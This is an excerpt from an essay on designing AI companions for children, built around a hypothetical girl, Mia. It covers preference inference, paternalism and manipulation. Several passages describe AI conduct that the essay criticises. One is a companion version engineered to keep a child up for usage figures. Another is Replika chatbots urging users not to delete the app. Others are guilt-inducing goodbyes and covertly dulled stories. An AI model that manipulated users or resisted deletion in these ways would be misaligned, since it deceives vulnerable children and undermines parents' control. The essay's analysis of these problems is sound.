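| Biases learned, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Biases learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. With nothing to suggest that people mostly pursue what they want, the program could not distinguish wanting from avoiding. Learning the biases clearly helped in the other two versions, but it did worse than an exact model of planning when the simulated person had no biases. The exact model collected 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the version that had learned from known wants. Shah and colleagues conclude that a practical system needs a mixture of learned and assumed biases.

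For Mia, a task where developers know what she wants might be saving pocket money for a bicycle she talks about constantly. They could see how often she buys sweets instead, and allow for a similar weakness when she chooses cartoons. This works only if she is equally weak-willed about both, and Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Her biases at ten may also change by the time she is eleven.

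*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tries a simpler correction, estimating each person's beta instead of setting it to 1. It tests this on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. With a better beta, developers would know how much weight to give Mia's preference, but in a single choice between two things, no positive beta can rank the book higher.

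Biases can also help an observer infer what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole no matter which of the two rewards beyond it is larger, so her path doesn't show which she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference. Children may reveal a good deal this way. A girl who overrates her chances will audition for the solo, while a more realistic girl who wants it just as much may not.

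Another approach is to collect reasons as well as choices. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preference data contain only the end result of someone's thinking about values, so developers struggle to distinguish real progress from arbitrary change. Suppose two children each choose the cartoon 73% of the time, one because her little brother watches it with her and the other because reading is still hard for her. Only the second child needs help. A companion could find out their reasons by asking, though children can't always explain their choices.

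*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes a more hopeful view, on the grounds that people want many things for the sake of other things. Someone who values a flu vaccination presumably values staying healthy, so a system that models this connection can infer values it has never observed. If Mia wants to join the swimming club's gala team, she has a reason to want enough sleep before morning training, even if she has never mentioned sleep. The method can infer less about a child, who has fewer wants to reason from.

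### How well children wait

The figure of 2 units for immediate fun was invented. A developer who wanted a real figure might turn to research on delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to choose between a small sum now and a larger sum later.

Lee, de Groot and colleagues (2013), in *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards*, offered 622 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 17 a choice between €50 after a week, a month or six months and a smaller amount immediately. Older pupils chose the €50 more often, although the change with age depended on the kind of school they attended. *The neurodevelopment of delay discounting for monetary rewards in pre-adolescent children* compared younger children with adults and found that the children discounted delayed money more steeply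 and took the immediate money more often. It suggests that children have weaker self-control and respond more strongly to rewards, and that a month may seem longer to them because they have little experience of waiting that long.

Willingness to wait doesn't always rise with age. In *Temporal reward discounting in children, adolescents, and emerging adults* (Scheres, Tontsch and colleagues, 2014), participants actually had to sit through the delays. The 13- to 17-year-olds chose to wait more often than both the 6- to 12-year-olds and the 18- and 19-year-olds. The groups were small (39 children, 28 adolescents and 55 young adults), and the adolescents may just have been especially keen to earn as much as possible. By contrast, *Undervaluing delayed rewards explains adolescents’ impulsivity in inter-temporal choice* found that adolescents were more impulsive than adults. In recordings of brain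 activity, the adolescents responded as strongly as the adults to immediate rewards but less strongly to delayed ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from the use of different tasks. Göllner, Ballhausen and colleagues (2018), in *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age*, note that researchers typically test children with something like the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for more, and give adolescents and adults questionnaires. Developers can't use these findings to calculate how much to correct for impatience in a ten-year-old's choice of cartoon. The findings do support the weaker conclusion that Mia's choices are better evidence of what she wants in the next ten minutes than of what will matter to her in a year.

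Choosing the immediate reward is sometimes sensible. A child whose family often breaks promises has good reason to take the marshmallow on the table. An evening's fun also has value in itself, so a correction to Mia's choices shouldn't remove all of it.

### Tastes a child hasn't discovered yet

Impatience biases children's choices among things they know, but children also choose things because they don't know what they are like. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that childhood is a time for exploring widely, before adult life rewards people for sticking with what works. If Mia picks a documentary about volcanoes, she may like volcanoes, or she may be finding out whether she does. A companion that took every such choice as a preference would show her too much about volcanoes.

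Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how to help someone who is still learning what she likes. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. In their version, a person and a robot play together:

1. The person asks for one of the machines, based on how well each has paid so far.
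2. The robot sees the request and decides which machine to play, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees what the machine pays. The robot doesn't.

For Mia, the machines could represent four activities, and the payment could represent her enjoyment. The companion sees what she asks for but can't feel how much she enjoys it.

If Mia already knew her tastes and only occasionally asked for the wrong thing, helping her would be easy. The companion could offer whatever she had asked for most often, and Chan and colleagues prove that it would make only a limited number of mistakes, however long it went on helping her. The same rule can fail badly if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose the first book she tries is dull, so she asks for cartoons. Cartoons become her most frequent request, so the companion offers more of them. She never tries a second book, so she has no reason to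 ask for one, and she continues to seem like a child who doesn't like reading. Chan and colleagues prove that this can continue for ever with someone who always asks for the option that has been best so far.

The solution is to make sure the child tries every option from time to time, though less and less often. If she most often asks for what has pleased her most so far, she and the companion will eventually settle on what she likes best. Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated learners and let each robot choose when to hand over control. The robots learned to have the person try every option first, then watch what she chose, and finally keep to what seemed to be her favourite. Robots trained to help someone who already knew her tastes skipped the first step.

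In the main experiment, each simulated person chose among four options in each of 50 rounds and earned either one point or nothing per round. The table shows the average change in points compared with playing alone.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot trained for this kind of learner | Robot that assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
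| Repeats an option that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options according to how likely each is to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost as well as possible | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, treating a learner as though she already knew her tastes was worse than leaving her alone. The largest gain came from helping the person who switched whenever an option gave no reward. That is a poor way to play alone, but it lets the robot tell exactly what happened in the previous round. Similarly, a child who abandons a book halfway through and says it was boring is easier to help than a polite child who finishes everything.

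*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn about a person's preferences without stepping in. The paper proves that if we assume only that her choices become nearly as good as possible over time, the observer can identify her favourite option but not how much she values the rest. Someone who always takes the same option might detest the others or like them just as much. If she instead keeps choosing by the formula with beta, and her own estimates of what she likes become accurate, the observer can work out how much she values the options from how often she picks each one.

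Even then, it is hardest to estimate how much a child values the options she seldom picks. Suppose Mia chooses the book on 27 evenings out of 100. One more evening with it would shrink the cartoon's estimated lead by only 0.05 units. If she had chosen it once in 100 evenings, one more would shrink the lead by 0.7 units. If she had never chosen it, the formula would give no finite estimate. A companion's estimates are therefore least reliable for things a child has hardly tried, which include most things for a ten-year-old.

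Both models assume that the person's tastes already exist and only need to be discovered. That may be close enough for cartoons and volcanoes, but a love of reading or of the violin depends partly on practice, on who encourages the child and on how she comes to see herself. Giving Mia a taste of each activity could create the preference that the companion then reports having found. Unlike children, the simulated people also learn only by simple rules and never grow up. Despite these limits, the models still support treating a child's refusal of something she has tried once, or never, as very weak evidence that it isn't for her.

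### Answers that change within a fortnight

Asking a child directly avoids some of the guesswork, but people can give different answers when asked the same question again. The best measurements of this come from adults. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers at Duke and Carnegie Mellon asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and participants could do up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

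On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every characteristic favoured the same patient, and changed their answers more often when the characteristics conflicted. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

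These changes made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the stable group. With one type of network, errors for the unstable group also tended to grow with time since training, and this trend was clear for three of the four sessions that the researchers trained on.

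Even with all this data, the researchers often couldn't tell why someone had changed. Many people relied on fewer characteristics from session to session. They might have been tired, or they might have worked out what they thought mattered most. Their choices would look the same in either case.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to children deciding about hobbies, but they do come from adults who answered identical questions within a fortnight, with no companion trying to influence them. If Mia says on Monday that she wants to quit the violin and on Thursday that she doesn't, a developer shouldn't treat either answer as a change of heart. A year of steady complaints would be stronger evidence that she wants to quit. A companion could keep such a record, provided it asked in the same way each time and didn't ask only after bad lessons.

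### Clicks, ratings and minutes

Companies mostly collect evidence that is easier to gather than repeated interviews. Each of the usual measures records something real but narrower than companies assume.

| Signal | What it measures | Why it might be high for Mia |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Whether something attracted her before she had seen it | The picture had an otter in it |
| Ratings | How she felt just afterwards, or what she was willing to say | The companion had flattered her |
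| Session length | How long she stayed | She was enjoying herself, or she was waiting for the end of a story |
| Return visits | Whether she came back | She likes it, or nobody else was free to play |

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on such signals is short-sighted. The benefits of using AI tend to come at once, when a user can report them, while many of the harms build up slowly and may never appear in a rating. An answer that saves a pupil effort will please her tonight, but she may have needed that effort to learn. Reassurance after a quarrel also feels good, but they cite research in which flattering AI made people less willing to repair a relationship.

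Measuring for longer doesn't necessarily solve this. Denton and colleagues recount how companies behind recommender systems found that clicks and likes often diverged from what users wanted in the longer run. Many then optimised for "long-term value", which in practice usually meant whether people were still using the platform months later, so they were still measuring engagement, only over a longer period. If version A has become a habit that Mia can't break, she will still be using it after twelve months, and it will score well on this measure.

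Denton and colleagues base their argument on a review of other research, some of which points the other way. Practising a difficult conversation with AI can give people confidence for the real one, and companions seem to help some people who already have a moderate social network. Having a place to talk without being judged may help adolescents with the normal work of forming an identity, although those who confided only in chatbots reported less sense of meaning and connection. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that long studies are hard to run at scale, and that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to one feature of a chatbot among many other influences. They have shown that short-term signals can mislead, but not how often those signals mislead when the user is a ten-year-old.

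Developers can still use these signals. A low rating is fairly good evidence that Mia had an unpleasant evening, and her evenings matter. But training a system to raise the numbers causes trouble, because it will learn to do whatever raises them most easily. The signals are safer as one set of observations among several, alongside measures that the companion can't improve just by being charming, such as her bedtime.

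### What parents and teachers add

Much of that other evidence has to come from adults. Mia's mother sees her at breakfast after a late night and knows that she cries before violin lessons but hums the pieces in the bath. Her teacher has taught dozens of children of the same age and can tell whether she avoids books because she finds them dull or because reading is still hard for her. A companion that sees only her evening choices has none of this evidence.

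Adults also supply the normative assumptions that developers can't get from behaviour. When Mia's mother says "She only picks cartoons when she's worn out", she is saying which of Mia's choices are mistakes. If she is right, developers know which row of the table at the start to believe. Parents can also name some of the known wants, such as the bicycle, that Shah and colleagues' better-performing method depends on.

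But these judgements vary with the person who makes them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which trivial changes in question order altered how people described their own values. Parents also have a stake. If Mia's father gave up the violin at twelve and regrets it, he may take her complaints for laziness and her humming as proof that she loves it. His report is another choice that someone has to interpret, and his own wants and biases can affect it.

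Parents also miss things. In the French survey, they underestimated how often their 11- and 12-year-olds used generative AI, and they probably know no more about what a child felt during a conversation they didn't see. Letting them read the conversations would fill that gap, but it would reduce the child's privacy and probably change what the child was willing to say. Teachers see children in a classroom, where they notice a noisy boy but may overlook a quiet, lonely girl with good marks. They may also judge a companion mainly by its effect on schoolwork.

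Agreement between several people is stronger evidence than any single report, as long as they formed their views separately. If Mia, her mother and her teacher each say that she has become more withdrawn since Christmas, they are unlikely to agree by coincidence. But the companion might email her parents a weekly summary of her mood and progress, which they then share with her teacher at parents' evening. If the developers later survey the parents and the school, all the answers may be based on the companion's own summaries.

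## When overriding a child's wishes for the child's good is justified

Suppose Mia's mother and teacher conclude, from separate evidence, that Mia needs to go to bed earlier, and they are right. Mia still wants to stay up talking to her AI companion. Knowing what is good for her doesn't settle whether anyone may overrule her, or who may do so.

### What counts as paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices, against their will, for their own good. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, breaks this down into three conditions. One person treats another paternalistically, by doing something or by failing to do it, if:

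- it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
- the other person hasn't consented to it
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will make the other person better off, or otherwise promote her interests or values

Version A of Mia's companion, which messages her during violin practice to keep her chatting, isn't paternalistic, because nobody designed it for her good. Version B, which steers her towards reading, may be. Dworkin requires only that she hasn't consented to the interference. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism towards Children*, notes that some philosophers require it to go against her actual will. Mia can't object to steering she hasn't noticed, so hidden steering is paternalistic by Dworkin's definition but may not be by theirs.

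Soft paternalism protects people from choices that aren't really their own, while hard paternalism overrides choices that are their own. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody nearby speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him cross, but a hard paternalist might not.

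Joel Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism, which overrides a person's choice only when it isn't voluntary enough. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, for Feinberg, a choice must be more voluntary to deserve protection when the possible harm is larger or more permanent. Arneson adds that a person's later approval can't turn hard paternalism into soft. Some young people knowingly take up smoking because it suits their image, and many regret it when they are older, but their choice was still voluntary. Stopping them because they would be thankful later is therefore hard paternalism. Arneson thinks that reason can sometimes be a good one, and calls it fanaticism to rule out a trivial interference that would prevent an enormous harm.

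Grill denies that children's frequent rashness makes all paternalism towards them soft. On Feinberg's account, a choice is distorted if it differs from how that person chooses when she is rested and not under pressure, so a child who is impulsive every day isn't making distorted choices just because she is impulsive. Ending Mia's chat at eleven at night, when she is exhausted and halfway through a cliffhanger, would be soft paternalism. Making her practise the violin after a year of steady complaints would probably be hard paternalism.

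A nudge changes how options appear without forbidding any of them or making any much harder or more expensive to choose, as when a school cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea, call it paternalism because it aims to make people better off by their own standards. Grill points out that some nudges seem manipulative because they bypass a person's reasoning, while others only prompt her to use it.

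Refusing to help usually interferes even less. If Mia asks the companion to write her book report and it declines, she can still write it herself, and a friend who declined wouldn't be controlling her. A refusal becomes interference when she has a right to what she asked for, such as information about her own health.

### Why children are an exception

Schapiro's *What is a child?* (1999) begins with the everyday view that it is wrong to treat someone like a child unless she is one. Mill held a version of this view. He argued that an adult's own good is never enough reason to exercise power over him, but exempted children from this rule. Dworkin notes that, for children, this shifts the burden of proof from the person who interferes to the person who objects. The exemption needs some defence because most people now think that children's interests matter just as much as adults', as *The Routledge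 Handbook of the Philosophy of Childhood and Children* (Gheaus, Calder and De Wispelaere) reports.

People usually defend overriding a child's wishes by saying that children judge badly. Howard Cohen, whose view Schapiro discusses in *Childhood and Personhood*, agrees that they do but denies that this gives anyone the right to overrule them. Many adults handle contracts or pensions badly, and we let them hire advisers rather than take the decisions away from them. Cohen would likewise give children agents to advise them from a very young age, and a good AI companion might do that job well. But Cohen insists that the child must be able to refuse this help.

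Schapiro argues that overriding a child's wishes can be justified because the child's choices, good or bad, aren't yet fully her own. Suppose a friend with severe depression sets out to quit a job she normally enjoys. Schapiro thinks you may be entitled to distract her, even by a trick, but only if the illness means the decision isn't really hers. A child's choices aren't fully hers because she hasn't finished working out a point of view from which to accept or reject her impulses. This is why a father may let his two-year-old choose her pyjamas but overrule a thin pair on a cold night. If he did the same to his wife, she would rightly object that he was treating her like a child.

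Grill doubts that lacking a settled point of view separates children from adults. Research on decision-making suggests that many adults lack one too, and an adult who drifts from one enthusiasm to the next still has the right to run his own life. Grill thinks that from about the age of seven most children have a will that works much like an adult's, though they use it less prudently. Grill's view is more convincing than Schapiro's for a ten-year-old who has wanted the same thing for a year, though Schapiro's fits a toddler well.

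Children's vulnerability is another reason to override their wishes, and accepting it doesn't require denying that they have a will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on childhood describes philosophers who would protect even capable children from decisions that could turn out very badly for them. Grill adds that interference may harm a child less than an adult, since she has fewer long-term plans to upset and feels less stigma. Some of that is circular, since children mind control less partly because adults control them all the time. Grill concludes that adults have no general licence to overrule children, but that overruling them is justified in many particular cases where the benefit is large and the harm small. That seems right, and it means that whether an adult should overrule a child depends on what a child of that age can do.

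### What young people can decide, calm and excited

The best evidence about children near Mia's age comes from medicine. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 161 young patients about taking part in clinical research. The interview tested whether each child could understand the facts, reason about them, see how they applied to her and state a choice. Children aged 11.2 and over were generally competent to decide, and those aged 9.6 and under were not. Mia's age falls in between, where competence varies from child to child. Children didn't seem to need to be older to make riskier or more complicated decisions.

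These ages depend on what score somebody decides is good enough. A child can also pass such an interview while relying on values she will soon outgrow. Hein and colleagues suggest asking both the child and the parents for consent once the child is twelve, and assessing children between ten and twelve individually. They also cite evidence that doctors and researchers tend to judge a child competent when she agrees with them. A companion's developers could easily make the same mistake and judge Mia mature for her age whenever she picks the book.

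Young people can usually decide whether to join a study calmly, with time to think and parents to ask, but they do worse when they are excited. *The developing adolescent brain* (Blakemore, 2026) describes a driving simulator in which adolescents took no more risks than adults when they were alone. Adolescents took more risks when friends were present, while adults drove as before. Fourteen-year-olds took fewer risks with their mothers there than when alone. Similarly, *Jokers in the deck* describes a card game in which adolescents weren't especially reckless when they had to say in advance how many cards they would turn over, but took more risks when they turned over one card at a time and saw each result.

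*Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility* cites a study of 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, which suggests that adolescents reason as well as adults by about 16 but don't match them in self-control, planning ahead and resisting pressure from friends until their twenties. The effect of puberty itself is less certain. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*, a review, found four laboratory studies in which puberty worsened decisions made under excitement, two in which it improved them and three that found no effect.

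A companion can create either condition. It can discuss the violin with Mia on a quiet Saturday, or offer her one more episode when she is struggling to stay awake. None of these experiments involved a companion, so they don't show whether its presence would affect a fourteen-year-old more like the presence of a friend or of her mother.

### From knowing best to being in charge

Someone who wanted to let the companion overrule Mia might argue as follows:

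1. Mia cannot yet weigh distant consequences.
2. So someone may sometimes decide for her good.
3. Whoever best knows her good may do so.
4. The companion knows it best.

It would follow that the companion may sometimes decide for her.

The first premise is only partly true. At ten, Mia can probably understand that she will forget how to play if she stops, but not how much she might care about that at twenty. Hein and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not fully grasp long-term consequences until they are 21. But few people of any age would pass a strict test of this kind. Feinberg thought that even a 15-year-old couldn't voluntarily invest in property, because someone that age lacks a "full visceral appreciation" of what it would mean over a lifetime, and Grill replies that no adult has that either. A safer premise is that Mia weighs distant consequences poorly, especially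 late in the evening.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first alone, since Cohen could accept that Mia judges badly and conclude only that she needs advice. It also depends on some mistakes harming her seriously when preventing them would do her little harm. With that added, it is hard to deny that overriding a child's wishes is sometimes justified, as when someone sends a ten-year-old to bed.

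The argument fails at its third premise. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, a retired child psychologist who lives next door to Mia might understand Mia's sleep better than her parents do, but would have no right to walk in at nine o'clock and take her tablet away.

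Estlund had already used the argument in a 2006 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound about whether economists should have more political power. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is at least a better reason than "because there are more of us". Caplan has a point that knowledge counts for something. If Mia's father is a dentist, it makes sense for her mother to leave decisions about braces to him. But both parents were already entitled to decide, and his knowledge only settles which of them should.

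Estlund's explanation of the fallacy applies less obviously to children. He thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones, so experts can't impose their rule on people who reasonably doubt their expertise. But nobody thinks a bedtime has to be acceptable to a five-year-old. Her parents, however, can reasonably doubt that a company knows what is good for her. The neighbour's case is also convincing without a theory of politics.

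A person can also keep authority over a decision when someone else knows better. Schapiro describes an adult student who has a better idea than her teacher about what the class should read next week. The teacher's decision stands because the student agreed to let the teacher choose when she enrolled. In an emergency, even a stranger who knows nothing about Mia may pull her out of the road, because there is no time to find anyone with a better claim to intervene.

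We also have reason to doubt the fourth premise, because Mia's behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what is good for her. But even a companion that understood her perfectly would be in the neighbour's position.

### What a teacher has that a companion lacks

Schapiro argues that adults must earn the right to govern a child by protecting her interests, including her interest in learning to govern herself, and by giving her reasons of a kind she could one day adopt as her own. Adults who are kind but treat her as a baby don't earn this right. Institutions add protections for when adults fall short, such as ways to hold them to account and to take back their power.

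| | Who answers for a bad decision | Whether the child comes first | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The teacher and the school | Professional duty, and usually affection | The school, or parents who move the child |
| Doctor | The doctor, before regulators and courts | Professional duty, with or without warmth | Usually the parents, and increasingly the child |
| Companion | At most, the company | Only if the company has designed it that way | Parents who delete it, perhaps against her protests |

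The companion does worst on accountability. A teacher who bullies a pupil can lose her job, and that fear restrains other teachers. Software has no job to lose, and although the company behind it does have something to lose, Mia's parents couldn't complain until they learned what the companion had decided and why.

Care is less straightforward, because an excellent surgeon may feel little for a patient, so warmth can't be essential. It matters more whose interests take priority when they conflict. A surgeon who operated to fill an empty slot in her schedule would be abusing her position, and a companion that kept Mia up to raise the month's usage figures would be abusing its position in the same way on the company's behalf.

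Parents can delete an app more easily than they can change schools, which seems to count in the companion's favour, but a child's attachment can make deleting it much harder. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, report that chatbots from Replika, a companion app, have urged users not to delete it, and that people have grieved when companion services shut down. Parents may therefore be least able to remove a companion when they most need to.

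A company could fix some of these problems by accepting legal liability, letting parents see and change every rule, and opening its records to outside inspectors. The companion would then resemble a timer that locks the tablet at nine, which has no authority of its own because it carries out the parents' decision. How much authority parents can delegate to a machine is a separate question, but the companion's authority would come from them, not from knowing more than the child. Without such an arrangement, a companion has roughly the standing of a well-informed acquaintance, who may speak up or decline to help but can't give orders.

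### Comfort now or growth later

Kirk and colleagues use the term socioaffective alignment for aligning an AI system with a person while accounting for how each influences the other over a long relationship. One of their central dilemmas is whether an AI system should give people what they want now or challenge them for their long-term benefit. An assistant that does everything for a user may give her a shallow sense of competence while her own skills decline. Kirk and colleagues suggest adding friction, meaning small obstacles that discourage her from handing over work she should do herself. They ask how to weigh present well-being against later well-being, but don't propose how much each should count.

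They would also allow the use of evidence and rational persuasion to change a person's habits, if the person seeks it. This works for an adult who asks for help to stop smoking, but ten-year-olds seldom ask anyone to make them practise. If the companion has to wait for Mia to ask, it will hardly ever challenge her; otherwise, somebody else has to decide when it should.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) faces the same difficulty. It argues that most alignment research tries to prevent harm, and that developers should also build AI that actively helps people flourish. It warns that such a system could be paternalistic, pushing users towards a few hidden values and excusing this as kindness. Its safeguard, called consented guidance, is to let users and communities choose the goals rather than have technocrats impose them. But if Mia is the user, the safeguard relies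 on judgment that everyone agrees is immature. If her parents are the users, they consent to guidance that she receives. If her community chooses, the dispute over Amish schooling arises again. The paper leaves open who may define flourishing, which is the main difficulty in the case of children.

The case against paternalism is stronger for an AI companion than for a parent. Parents with odd ideas about the good life affect one household, but a company with odd ideas could affect every child who uses its product. A company can also describe almost anything as good for the child, including features that increase sales. Children also need practice at making decisions, and a companion that always stepped in before they made a mistake would give them very little.

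There is still a good case that a companion that never resists a child fails her. A good influence on a ten-year-old sometimes criticises her, but Replika's chief executive, quoted by Kirk and colleagues, asked how anyone could fail to love something that is always there and never criticises. Kirk and colleagues also cite research that associates overpraise with a risk of narcissism in children, and warn that relationships without friction may leave people worse at compromise. Hein and colleagues report that parenting with direction and limits is correlated with a better capacity for independent decisions in adolescence. This correlation concerns parents rather than AI companions, but it counts against the idea that resistance must stunt a child's independence.

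A companion that agrees to everything still influences the child because, as Sunstein and Thaler point out, any way of presenting choices makes some of them more likely. When it says yes to another hour, it affects how Mia spends her evening.

Distinguishing between resisting Mia and overriding her removes much of the conflict. A friend who says "You always want to give up after a bad lesson" is resisting her and may annoy her, but Mia still makes the decision.

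### Mia at five, ten and sixteen

Suppose Mia has a companion from age five to sixteen, and apart from any limits her parents have set, it has only the standing of an acquaintance. This is roughly what it could do for her good at each age.

| | At five | At ten | At sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | No more stories after the bedtime her parents set | No finished book report, but help with writing one | Only for serious harm, much as with an adult |
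| Adding friction | Little use, as she won't spend a pause thinking | A short delay that she knows about and can get past | A delay at heated moments, which she can turn off when calm |
| Giving unwanted advice | Brief and simple | Once, with a reason, then drop it | Once, unless she has told it to stop |
| Steering silently | Only distractions her parents know about and would use themselves | No | No |

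Refusing a child's request needs the least authority, because the companion controls only its own actions. Refusal needs more care as the child grows, because a sixteen-year-old may need, and be entitled to, a detailed answer about medicines that a five-year-old has no use for.

A companion is justified in slowing down a child's choice for as long as it takes to find out whether the choice is really the child's own, much as one might hold a man back from an unsafe bridge long enough to warn him. If Mia, at sixteen, wants to send a furious message to her best friend at midnight, the companion can suggest waiting until morning. If she still wants to send it after breakfast, the companion should help her or let her send it herself. If it kept extending the delay until she gave up, it would in effect be forbidding her to send it.

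Mill did not object to advice, even when it was unwanted, although Grill notes that some philosophers now consider even rational persuasion potentially paternalistic. The worry with a companion is repetition. An aunt who thinks Mia should keep up the violin says so at Christmas, but a companion could say so every evening for a year. It would do better to support her autonomy in the way the encyclopedia entry on childhood describes, by giving her information and reasons, taking an interest in how she feels, and offering choices that reflect her feelings.

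Silent steering requires more authority than any of the other methods because Mia has no chance to refuse it. Adults distract small children from the sweets at the checkout without telling them, and a companion might do something similar when Mia is five, if her parents know. By ten she can follow an explanation, so the companion has much less excuse for not giving her one. The secrecy is also wrong in itself, separately from the companion's lack of authority.

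All these permissions have to shrink as Mia gets older. Drerup (2017), in *What Exactly (if Anything) Is Wrong with Paternalism Towards Children?*, describes wide agreement that paternalism in education is legitimate only within limits of principle, time and subject. Parents find out that they have reached the time limit when their daughter starts to resist angrily. A companion has no such reminder unless its developers build one in. If it still treated Mia at sixteen as it had at ten, it would be overstepping even if its advice about the violin were sound.

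## Covert influence on children

Covert influence is influence whose aim or method is hidden from the person influenced. Suppose Mia's AI companion makes its stories duller after half past eight to get her to go to bed. She goes to bed without noticing that the stories were made dull, or why. If her mother had told her that the tablet goes off at nine, Mia could have complained, bargained or asked why. Her parents might even prefer the dull stories, since they avoid an argument.

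A companion can also hide only its method or only its aim. It could tell Mia that it is there to get her reading, but not that it chooses each evening's topics to lead up to a book. Or it could play its mystery game with her openly without telling her that the game is meant to make her a reader.

### What makes influence manipulative

Many people would call the dull stories manipulative. One of several philosophical accounts defines manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a version for online products, in which a manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. This explains why the stories seem underhand even though an early night is good for Mia. But manipulation isn't always hidden. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives the example of an app that answers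 a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" A user can see what the question is for and still stay.

According to another account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A flashing badge on an icon gives nobody a reason to open the app, but people open it. However, much harmless influence also bypasses reasoning, such as the smell of toast or a friend's good mood. Manipulators can also use reasons. Someone who wanted Mia to quit the violin could give her six true arguments against it and leave out the arguments for continuing.

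On the trickery account, manipulating someone means leading them into a mistake, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Flattery is one example. Robert Noggle, who proposed a version of this account, judges the mistake by the manipulator's own standards, so a father who sincerely passes on a groundless fear of dogs isn't manipulating his son. This version is hard to apply to AI companions because software may not have standards of its own. We would have to use the standards of the developers, who may never see the conversation.

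Manipulation may also be pressure, such as nagging or sulking, that makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible. This definition covers the guilty goodbye but not the dull stories, which put no pressure on Mia.

The accounts give different verdicts on the two versions of Mia's companion.

| Is it manipulation? | Version A's bedtime cliffhangers | Version B's mystery game |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if Mia doesn't know why the stories stop where they do | Yes, until somebody tells her what the game is for |
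| Bypassing reason | Yes, since they work best when she is too tired to think | Partly, since she reads to get the clue |
| Trickery | Yes, if they make the ending seem more important than it is | No, as long as it tells her nothing false |
| Pressure | Mild, but worse if it acts hurt when she leaves | No, unless it sulks when she stops playing |

Each account leaves out something that another covers, so a company could clear its product by picking a convenient definition. It seems safer to treat all four as warning signs. Hidden influence is probably the most serious for a ten-year-old, because she can't tell her mother about influence she doesn't notice, as she could about a companion that nags.

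Persuasion is easier to separate from manipulation than teaching is. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Teaching depends more on trust, because pupils who learn that the Earth goes round the Sun can't check it right away. But a good teacher also shows pupils how people check such claims, so they can eventually find the teacher's mistakes.

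Habit training looks more like manipulation, because it relies on repetition rather than reasons. Parents get a three-year-old to brush her teeth with a song and a sticker chart before she can understand tooth decay. But she knows what they want her to do, they will explain why as soon as she can follow, and she can drop the habit when she is older. Version B would be similar if it told Mia that the mystery game was meant to get her reading.

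### The Primer's secret

Version B has a well-known precedent in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which a poor girl called Nell acquires the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer. This interactive book tells her stories about a Princess Nell and adapts them to what she does. Matuschak (2024) reports in *Exorcising us of the Primer* that most technologists interested in learning dream of building the Primer.

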